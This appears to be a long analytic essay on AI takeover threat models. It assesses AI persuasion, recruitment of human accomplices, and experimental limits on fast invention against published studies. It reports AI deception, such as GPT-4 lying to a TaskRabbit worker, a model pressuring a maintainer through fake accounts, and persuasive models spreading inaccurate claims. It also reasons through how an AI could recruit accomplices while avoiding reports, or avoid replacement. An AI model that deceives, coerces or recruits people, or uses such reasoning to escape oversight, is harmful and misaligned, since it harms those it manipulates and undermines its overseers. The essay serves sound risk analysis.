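Loup-vaillant mentioned a more dramatic piece of evidence, the AI-box games that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer, and a volunteer who felt sure they would never release such an AI played its gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in each of the first two games, which he played for small stakes. He later played three more for much larger sums, winning one and losing two.

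He has never published the transcripts, so nobody can check whether his arguments would work on a guard with real responsibilities. Releasing an imaginary AI also harms no one. And because a person played the AI, the games could not show whether a machine can learn to persuade, which was Kruel's main doubt. At most, they suggest that a few hours of text conversation can make some people give up a firm resolution.

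### Changing opinions

Researchers have since tested real AI systems on many thousands of people. In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a person, and rate it again. A comparison group has a neutral conversation. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

One early experiment used AI to try to change conspiracy beliefs, which are notoriously resistant to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Science*, which published the study, later warned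 readers of errors in the screening of participants and in the public data (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and still found a reduction of about 20%.

The facts supported the model's case in that experiment. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. An AI trying to recruit people for a takeover would usually have a much weaker case.

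*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on elections, where neither side is simply wrong. It randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, the pro-Kamala Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Donald Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. These effects are larger than political advertisements usually achieve, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

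*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots and a campaign video in the same experiment, measuring support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The video raised support by 13.5 points compared with an unrelated video, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation lasted seven turns, so the chatbots also got more of people's attention.

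### Contests with human persuaders

A human opponent is a harder comparison than a video because a person can answer questions. In a 2025 study, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those facts, it had no reliable advantage over humans.

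But the human debaters had no money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered human persuaders bonuses for success. Of 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz, some alone and the rest with a partner who tried to steer them towards the right or wrong answer. They earned money for correct answers, so following bad advice cost them money.

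In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, at 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. Another model, DeepSeek v3, beat the human persuaders only when it was deceiving people.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It began about 13 points ahead and lost roughly one point with each question, while the human persuaders stayed level. If someone remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, Claude's later success with that person fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, because people had learned to discount its advice. This supports Kruel's view, because to keep a recruit for months, an AI would have to avoid lies that a stranger can catch within minutes.

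*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier studies disagreed about whether AI or human persuaders did better, and that differences in experimental context explained much of the disagreement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) was a much tougher test. It compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics.

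| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
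| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

None of the individual estimates for laypeople and debaters exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

### What made the models persuasive

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

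An earlier and larger project had pointed the same way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain and varied one feature at a time:

- Size: a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- Later training: two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.
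- Instructions: telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Telling it to use moral appeals or sympathetic listening made it less persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade.
- Personal tailoring: information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, and never more than 1.

The last result suggests that Salvi's finding about personal facts does not hold widely. The advantage of facts may not be universal either. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of instruction slightly increased Claude's effect but cut GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

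The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. Using it to choose the best of at least 12 replies raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9. That made the Llama model, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The second model had learned from 56,283 conversations with real people, the sort of practice Kruel thought an AI would need. An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, so that much practice need not take long.

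But the small model could already move people by 6 points without it. It had learned from a huge amount of text and 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation, with no training in persuasion. Commercial models also learn from human ratings of their answers, but the small model's result shows that persuasion doesn't depend on practising it with people. Kruel's claim that an AI could not pick up such skills by studying what people have written is *contradicted*, at least for conversations in text.

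The skill is narrower than the one he had in mind. A pick-up artist has to read a person's mood and adjust to it, whereas these models won mostly by supplying more arguments than a person could type. These results don't show whether the models can also gain someone's trust over a long period.

Making models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that checkers rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive.

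Participants in the contest with the debaters did not seem to notice false claims, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied. False claims about public policy are hard to catch during a chat, especially for someone who knows little about the subject. A quiz taker who knows the answer can catch a lie at once, which may be why Liu's participants learned to distrust Claude.

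### How much lasts outside the experiment

The effects of persuasion tend to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations with the AI or human persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. An AI that needed a recruit to keep a secret for a year would presumably have to persuade them repeatedly.

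Attention is a bigger obstacle to mass persuasion. Participants in these studies were paid, and many spent ten or fifteen minutes discussing policy with a stranger, which few people would do for free. Participants also heard only one side, whereas voters in a real election hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns, which can also use AI. The participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

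The evidence from ordinary use is less alarming than the experiments. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots to research the 2024 election in the week before it. In its experiments, researching political issues with a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones almost exactly as much as searching the web did. But these chatbots had not been instructed to push a view.

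Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an unauthorised field test on Reddit in 2024 and 2025. Their AI accounts posted more than a thousand comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds, sometimes posing as trauma counsellors or victims of abuse. Many users argued with the accounts for months without realising they were AI, and the forum's users learned of the experiment only after the researchers told the moderators. A draft of the results reported success rates several times higher than those of ordinary users, but the researchers abandoned publication after an outcry, so other scientists have not been able to examine the study properly.

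### From agreeing to acting

Changing people's opinions is of little use to an AI unless someone acts on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to go to another website and give their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive one of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

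Across 15 combinations of models and conversation types, the effect on opinions had no detectable correlation with the effect on signatures. Giving people information about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so a recruiter can look for people who already partly agree instead of trying to convert others.

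The team that ran the debating contest also asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. The donations were real money, but they were small and went to a cause that few would be ashamed to support. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

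### Fraud

Fraudsters try to get people to act against their own interests, with more than pennies at stake. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written phishing emails, which try to get people to click a harmful link, on 101 volunteers. The AI looked up each target online and wrote a personal message. Of those who received these messages, 54% clicked the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary junk mail. Kruel had said that an AI could not learn to write convincing emails from studies and videos.

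Criminals have also used AI in much larger deceptions than getting someone to click. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters. He had suspected the first message, but then joined a video call in which AI-generated copies of the chief financial officer and other colleagues confirmed the request. Although people planned the fraud and used AI only for the faces and voices, the fake call overcame the suspicion that Kruel had predicted.

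The research closest to Kruel's pick-up artist concerns romance scams, in which a fraudster befriends someone online for weeks before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a small experiment in which volunteers exchanged messages for a week with partners they believed were human. The AI partners gained more trust than the human ones, and 46% of the volunteers complied with the AI's request at the end, compared with 18% for the humans. The request was harmless, and a week is short for a romance scam. But the AI built trust over several days, which the political experiments did not require.

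### Attachment

Some people become attached to a chatbot even when it isn't trying to win them over. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social contact in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. The institute also studied a Reddit community for users of companion chatbots. During one outage, members posted more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described anxiety, lost sleep or other signs of withdrawal.

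Users' attachment to a model can affect what a company does with it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the protest, but an AI that wanted to avoid replacement would benefit from having thousands of such users, even if it told them no secrets.

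In at least one case, a chatbot encouraged a serious crime. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot called Sarai, which said it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin. But Chail was psychotic and brought the plan to the chatbot himself. The case shows that an agreeable companion can be dangerous for a vulnerable person, but it doesn't show that an AI can talk someone into a crime they had not considered.

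### Working for an AI

An AI can get people to do many jobs just by paying them. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI let an outside group test whether the model could get help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model needed the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had helped the model use the website, but the model made up the lie itself.

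People will also help an AI when they know it is one. In 2025 a project called AI Village gave four AI agents the goal of writing a story and sharing it with 100 people in person. The agents found a volunteer to host the event, and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco to hear the story. The organisers' livestream had given the agents an audience that an unknown AI would lack. But the host and guests knew an AI had invited them, and came because they found the idea interesting.

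In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents advertise physical jobs to people. Many people signed up, although much of the early work seems to have been publicity for AI companies. Agents can therefore already hire someone to collect a parcel, and couriers rarely ask why a customer wants something delivered. An AI can also pressure people instead of paying them. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to do this by using fake accounts against the maintainer of a real software project.

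Kruel's expectation that people would grow suspicious is therefore *weakened*. It fails for small jobs that look innocent, and the people who do them may never learn what they were for. But it may well hold for a job as large and strange as building a secret chip factory, because hundreds of engineers would want to know who the customer was.

### Recruits who know what they are doing

A takeover might also need people who understand that they are breaking the law, such as a guard who opens a door or an engineer who hides a copy of the AI. None of the experiments tested anything close to this. Someone who moves 13 points towards a policy on rail ownership loses nothing and can change back, whereas someone who commits a crime for an AI risks prison and has to keep lying to friends and colleagues. The people best placed to help, such as staff at an AI company, are also likely to understand what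 the request means.

However, humans have recruited people through text messages. In March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had arranged the attack over Telegram with contacts linked to Russia's Wagner Group. The exchange did not require a handler with a body, so an AI could in principle have sent the same messages. But the police caught Earl, and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

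The average effect of a conversation is a poor guide to this kind of recruitment, because the recruiter needs only a few unusual people. Suppose an AI offers an illegal job to 10,000 people. If one in a thousand accepts, it has ten recruits, but if one in a hundred reports the offer, the authorities have a hundred reports, probably before the ten have done anything. The AI could lower that risk by approaching only people who seem angry, lonely or short of money, and by starting with legal errands. It would still have to guess correctly nearly every time, and some of its recruits could later confess or ask for more money.

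AI companies can make this harder by training models to refuse, and a person who receives a strange offer can now ask another chatbot whether it looks like a scam. But people can remove the refusals from open-weight models, and a devoted follower may not want a second opinion.

No one has tested whether an AI could recruit people and keep them working against their own interests for months. Romance scams show that some people will ruin themselves for a stranger they know only online, and the week-long experiment suggests that AI can do at least the early part of a scammer's job. But a scammer can disappear once the victim has paid. An AI that relied on an accomplice to keep its servers running would have to keep that person loyal, even after they began to understand what it was trying to do.

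## Whether new technology needs slow experiments in the real world

Accomplices would be much more useful to an AI if it had a powerful new technology for them to build. In the three-day scenario that Kelly quoted, the AI designs such a technology in a few hours of thought. Kelly criticized this step more strongly than any other.

### Thinking and waiting

Kelly called the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem "thinkism". He thought it confused intelligence with work. Without experiments, prototypes and failures, Kelly wrote, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". For example, nobody has yet collected the facts that would explain how cells age, and reading old papers more cleverly won't reveal them. An AI also couldn't produce a working fusion reactor within a day by thinking about every past nuclear experiment.

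Experiments also take time, however smart the scientists are. Cells don't grow or age faster for a brilliant scientist, and even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The collider was a timely example, because Kelly published the essay on 29 September 2008, ten days after an electrical fault damaged the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN had only just switched on. Repairs took more than a year. In 2012 physicists used the machine to find the Higgs boson, 48 years after theorists had predicted it.

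Kelly expected that people would one day simulate whole cells on computers, and that the simulations would run much faster than real cells. But someone would have to check each simulation against real cells, which would work no faster than before. He accepted that an AI would speed science up, perhaps a great deal, and would ask questions no human would think of. He denied only that discoveries would come instantly, or even within a year of the AI's appearance.

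Kruel worried instead that an AI might not know what to look for. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* compares intelligence to a searchlight for "unknown unknowns", and Kruel doubted that a brighter light would help much if each discovery lay farther away than the last. In the 2012 thread he gave the example of Benoît Mandelbrot, who studied fractals without knowing that film-makers would use them to draw landscapes. Kruel thought such discoveries happen because many people explore unpromising routes at the same time. On this view, an AI needs a whole society around it, because it would miss many discoveries if it followed only its own best guesses.

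### Learning more from each experiment

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, argues that people often fail to draw conclusions from what they already have. The Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with people on board was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through one until the 17th century. A better mind might have made these advances much sooner. The examples also count somewhat against Kruel, because whole civilizations of people trying different things failed to invent the balloon for two thousand years.

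The reply then lists ways an AI could get results sooner. It could run smaller and faster experiments, run many at once, and choose the most informative ones. Robots could already test 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, and a very good experimenter might learn from ten experiments what a weaker one learns from a thousand. Once an AI had checked a simulation against reality, it could replace further tests with the simulation, which could run millions of times faster.

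*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, during which it estimates that innovation became three or four times faster. This example is weaker than it looks, because Britain had working radar and Germany had flown a jet aircraft before the war began, and governments sped up progress mainly by paying for more people and equipment. The war shows that experimental work can go faster, which Kelly hadn't denied, but not that thought can replace experiments.

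### A limit on the gain from faster thought

Both sides agreed that an AI would speed science up and that it would still need some experiments. They disagreed about the size of the gain, and a formula from computing makes the disagreement exact. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The same reasoning applies to research. Let p be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and s the factor by which an AI speeds up the thinking. Then:

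speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, eight of them spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would do the thinking in 0.8 years and finish the project in 2.8 years, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even if the thinking took no time, the experiments would still take two years, so the project would go only five times as fast. The millionfold speedup that MIRI imagined in its reply to Davis would give almost the same result.

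The formula assumes that the AI needs the same experiments as people, but *Think Twice* disputes this. If better planning also cuts the experimental time by a factor e, the term (1 − p) becomes (1 − p)/e. If e is 10, the two years of experiments shrink to about ten weeks.

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Thinking ten times faster | Infinitely fast thinking | Infinitely fast thinking and a tenth of the experimental time |
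|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 5 times | 50 times |
| 0.95 | 6.9 times | 20 times | 200 times |
| 0.99 | 9.2 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

How much an AI could cut the time spent on experiments therefore matters much more than how fast it could think. Running experiments in parallel helps only up to a point, because some depend on the results of others. If ten experiments must be done in sequence and each takes a week, the work takes ten weeks even with unlimited equipment.

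Nobody knows the value of p for science as a whole, and it varies widely between fields. The evidence since 2008 is easiest to understand when sorted by how often researchers have to test their ideas in the physical world.

### Games and proofs

The rules of chess determine the result of every move, so a program never has to test moves in the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which answered Kruel's question about chess, played 44 million games against itself in nine hours of training. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to match that. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

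Mathematics is far less tidy than chess, but a mathematician can also test an idea without a physical experiment. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in the field. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that the proof's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written.

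Volunteers needed only a day to check the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but finding it had taken much longer. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) summarizes press coverage that described months of repeated work by Claude under expert guidance, and contrasted it with 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

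In mathematics, then, a thought that passes the check is already a result. The Riemann proof shows that Kelly's phrase "thoughts but not results" doesn't apply in fields where p is close to 1, though it doesn't refute him, because his examples all came from biology and physics. Recent AI discoveries of weaknesses in cryptography suggest that such fields can matter outside universities too.

Kruel's claim that discovery needs a whole society trying many things is *weakened*. The Riemann proof does depend on many people's work, since it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to a mathematician in Torres's digest. But that work was already in print, and an AI can read it without anyone exploring further. A company can also have thousands of copies of a model try unpromising approaches at once. Kruel could fairly answer that people had posed the problem long ago, whereas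 Mandelbrot noticed a subject that hardly anyone was studying. The Riemann proof doesn't show that an AI can do that.

### Experiments that people had already done

In the scenario Kelly quoted, the AI solves protein folding in a few hours, and sceptics at the time often criticized this step. Biologists had spent half a century trying to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem. In a contest on proteins whose structures were not yet public, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

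DeepMind trained AlphaFold in about eleven days, but collecting the data took far longer. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. Researchers had worked out each structure by experiment, often over months or years, and the archive's managers estimate that a structure typically costs about $100,000. At that price, the 170,000 structures would have cost about $17 billion.

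AlphaFold supports both sides. The scenario was right that an AI could predict protein shapes quickly, without simulating every atom, but AlphaFold could do this because generations of laboratory workers had already spent the calendar time Kelly was talking about. An AI can use their results without repeating the experiments, and can draw any conclusions from them that people have missed. It doesn't have this advantage on questions for which nobody has collected data.

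Predicting a protein's shape is also far from enough to build a working device. *Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong post that took Kelly's side against Yudkowsky, pointed out that AlphaFold gave only one stable shape per protein, although real proteins move, and that it left out the other molecules a protein works with. In 2024, Google DeepMind addressed much of the second problem with AlphaFold 3, again by training on laboratory structures. A commenter under the post suggested that an AI could avoid the remaining gaps by designing machines from many simple parts, using only those whose behavior it could predict.

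Better prediction has already reduced the number of experiments needed for some tasks. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington used the AI program RFdiffusion to design proteins that attach to chosen targets. About 19% of the designs worked in the laboratory, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the group's earlier method on the same targets. A laboratory that once had to test thousands of designs might now test a few dozen. This result strongly supports *Think Twice*, at least for one step of one kind of project.

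### Laboratories run by an AI

Most new questions in biology still require experiments. In a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026, GPT-5 chose the experiments and robots carried them out. The goal was to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell by 40% compared with the previous best recipe.

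GPT-5 beat the earlier record after three rounds, which took two months. A model can read a set of results and propose new mixtures within minutes or hours, so nearly all of that time went into preparing and running the experiments. Testing thousands of mixtures at once saved a lot of work, but each round could not start until the previous one had finished. People also supplied the robots with chemicals and helped improve the procedures, and the project covered only one test protein. An AI with such a laboratory could therefore do much more science per year than people can, but it would not come close to what the three-day scenario requires.

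AI can also design things more complicated than a recipe. In September 2025 a team at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced the first complete virus genomes written by an AI. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the team had kept viruses that infect people, animals or plants out of the models' training data. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses.

This result is impressive because no biologist understands even a small virus well enough to write one from scratch. But the models could not predict which 16 designs would work, so the team had to test them, and about 95% failed. Testing was practical because bacteria reproduce quickly and the tests are cheap. With a slower organism or a more expensive machine, the same failure rate would be a serious obstacle.

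### Medicines and patients

Experiments on people take much longer than experiments on bacteria. In a study of drug development from 2011 to 2020, BIO, an American trade association for biotechnology companies, found that a successful drug took 10.5 years on average to get from its first trial in people to approval. Only 7.9% of the drugs that entered trials were approved.

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for a lung disease and to design a drug against it. AI sped up the search for a candidate, which took only about 18 months, but this was already the shortest part of the work. The company published results from a 71-patient trial more than four years later, in June 2025, and larger trials were still to come.

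Moderna's Covid vaccine is an even clearer case, although people designed it. They settled on the design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the company made a first batch for testing within 45 days. *Contra EY* lists that speed among the fastest achievements in engineering. American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18, about 340 days after the sequence was published. If an AI had done the design in a second, it would have shortened the whole project by less than 1%.

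Much of the wait came from the trial itself rather than from bureaucracy. Moderna gave the vaccine or a placebo to 30,000 volunteers and then had to wait until enough of them caught Covid in everyday life. The final analysis included 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. More thinking could not have produced those cases sooner, though a larger trial would have.

The vaccine's eleven-month timetable was still only about a tenth of the usual length. Companies and governments saved time by running several stages at once and paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The design was quick partly because scientists had studied related viruses for years. When people care enough about a result, they can greatly cut the time experiments take, and an AI with their cooperation could benefit in the same way.

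The evidence so far supports Kelly's claim that an AI could not figure out how the human body works just by reading and thinking. AI systems have been trained on most of the published literature on the body and can answer questions about it better than many specialists, but researchers still learn whether a drug works by giving it to patients.

### Hands without training

An AI without robots would need people to do its physical work. In the three-day scenario, somebody correctly mixes the contents of a parcel without knowing what they are. Kelly didn't question this step, but it has turned out to be one of the few parts of the scenario that researchers can test with volunteers.

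Active Site, a nonprofit research group, ran a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology and published it in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

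The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. On the task with the largest gap, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers combined all the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so AI may have made no difference.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a very different result for work at a computer. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and they beat experts on several tests. The models working alone often did better still. The contrast suggests that the beginners at the bench did not mainly lack information. They had to handle small amounts of liquid, keep samples clean and notice when something looked wrong, and written answers help only a little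 with those tasks.

The bench trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. A model that watches through a camera and corrects mistakes as they happen might help far more than one that answers typed questions. An AI could also hire trained technicians, who would be more skilled but also more likely to ask what they were making. Even so, the trial is a reason not to assume that a capable AI can get skilled laboratory work from a willing but untrained person.

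### Results that are hard to check

Proofs are both faster and easier to evaluate than laboratory work. A computer can tell at once whether a proof is valid, so developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it whenever it succeeds. It is much harder to tell whether an experiment was worth doing or what its result means.

In 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California announced that its robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and concluded that none of the materials were new. They thought the software had misread its measurements, so that known substances looked like new ones. It took human experts weeks to work out what the robots had made.

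Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their group had AI agents carry out open-ended research on AI itself and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The group plans to repeat the test as models improve. This is one early result, and an AI may be able to use discoveries that wouldn't meet the reviewers' standards for a paper. But it fits the evidence so far, since the most impressive AI discoveries have come from fields where a computer can check the answer.

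Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly. They accept that clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine, but they want people to also ask whether simulated tests could replace some trials and whether regulators could work differently. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They grouped AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping its control.

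An AI attempting a takeover would not need a regulator's approval, so it could ignore some of the rules that slow companies down. But it would find it harder to use hospitals, large laboratories and volunteers, at least for work it had to hide. A commenter under *Contra EY* thought an AI would need a lot of trial and error to develop a major new technology. He expected it to be considerably faster than people if they cooperated with it, but said a need for secrecy might slow it down a lot.

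### A delay or a barrier

Kelly told his readers they could relax because thinkism doesn't work. That conclusion goes further than his argument, because an AI that keeps running can wait for a slow experiment to end. His objection is *upheld so far* against the three-day timetable and any story in which an AI invents a decisive physical technology in a week, but it gives no reason to think that an AI could never invent one.

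*Contra EY* estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers, based on how long earlier technologies took to develop. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working airplane, and another 23 passed before anyone mass-produced one. Vaccines like Moderna's took 36 years from the first laboratory work. The post's author still expected a bad outcome. He imagined an AI spending those decades persuading people to let it run supply chains and complex experiments, then killing them once it no longer needed them.

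The figure of 30 years is hard to defend, though. A commenter replied that some of these inventions were slow because few people were working on them. The post counts 63 years between an early submarine in 1800 and the first one to sink a warship, but for much of that time hardly anyone was trying to build a better one. Historical delays include time that people wasted as well as time that was physically necessary, and an AI would have to accept only the necessary time. But some industrial delays are hard to avoid. Even with the specialized machines in place, a new chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to make from raw materials.

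The atomic bomb shows both the power of theory and its limits. American physicists were so sure of their uranium design that they never tested a complete uranium bomb before the attack on Hiroshima. They were less sure of the more complicated plutonium design, so they carried out a full test of it in July 1945. People have therefore built a decisive weapon that worked the first time, although they relied on years of measurements of its parts. But getting enough uranium took more than two years and tens of thousands of workers in enormous new factories, which better physicists could not have built overnight.

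There may also be no invention that would give an AI the advantage the fast scenario needs. Demski rated the danger from self-copying nanotechnology as low because he thought living cells were already close to the best possible replicators. If he was right, no number of experiments would give an AI a replicator much better than a living cell. Whether a decisive technology exists is *untested*.

The slower scenario from the 2012 thread avoids this problem because it needs no new technology. People have often seized countries with existing weapons because soldiers and officials obeyed them. An AI could try to do the same by gaining control of existing armies, companies and computer systems, or by making itself indispensable to the people who run them. Kelly's argument applies to this route only in that the AI would have to deal with people and institutions at their own pace. But the AI would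 have to defeat or win over opponents who had the same weapons, and it could not count on an invention to make up for a failure at hacking or recruitment.

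## Whether one AI could improve quickly and pull far ahead

Well-armed opponents would pose little threat to an AI that became far more capable than all of them together. In most takeover stories, the AI gains that lead through recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement speeds up the next. Hanson doubted that one project could keep such improvements to itself, and Kruel doubted that they would come quickly.

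### A company that planned to outgrow the world

In the 2008 posts collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that plans to repeatedly use its tools to improve its tools, keeping the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

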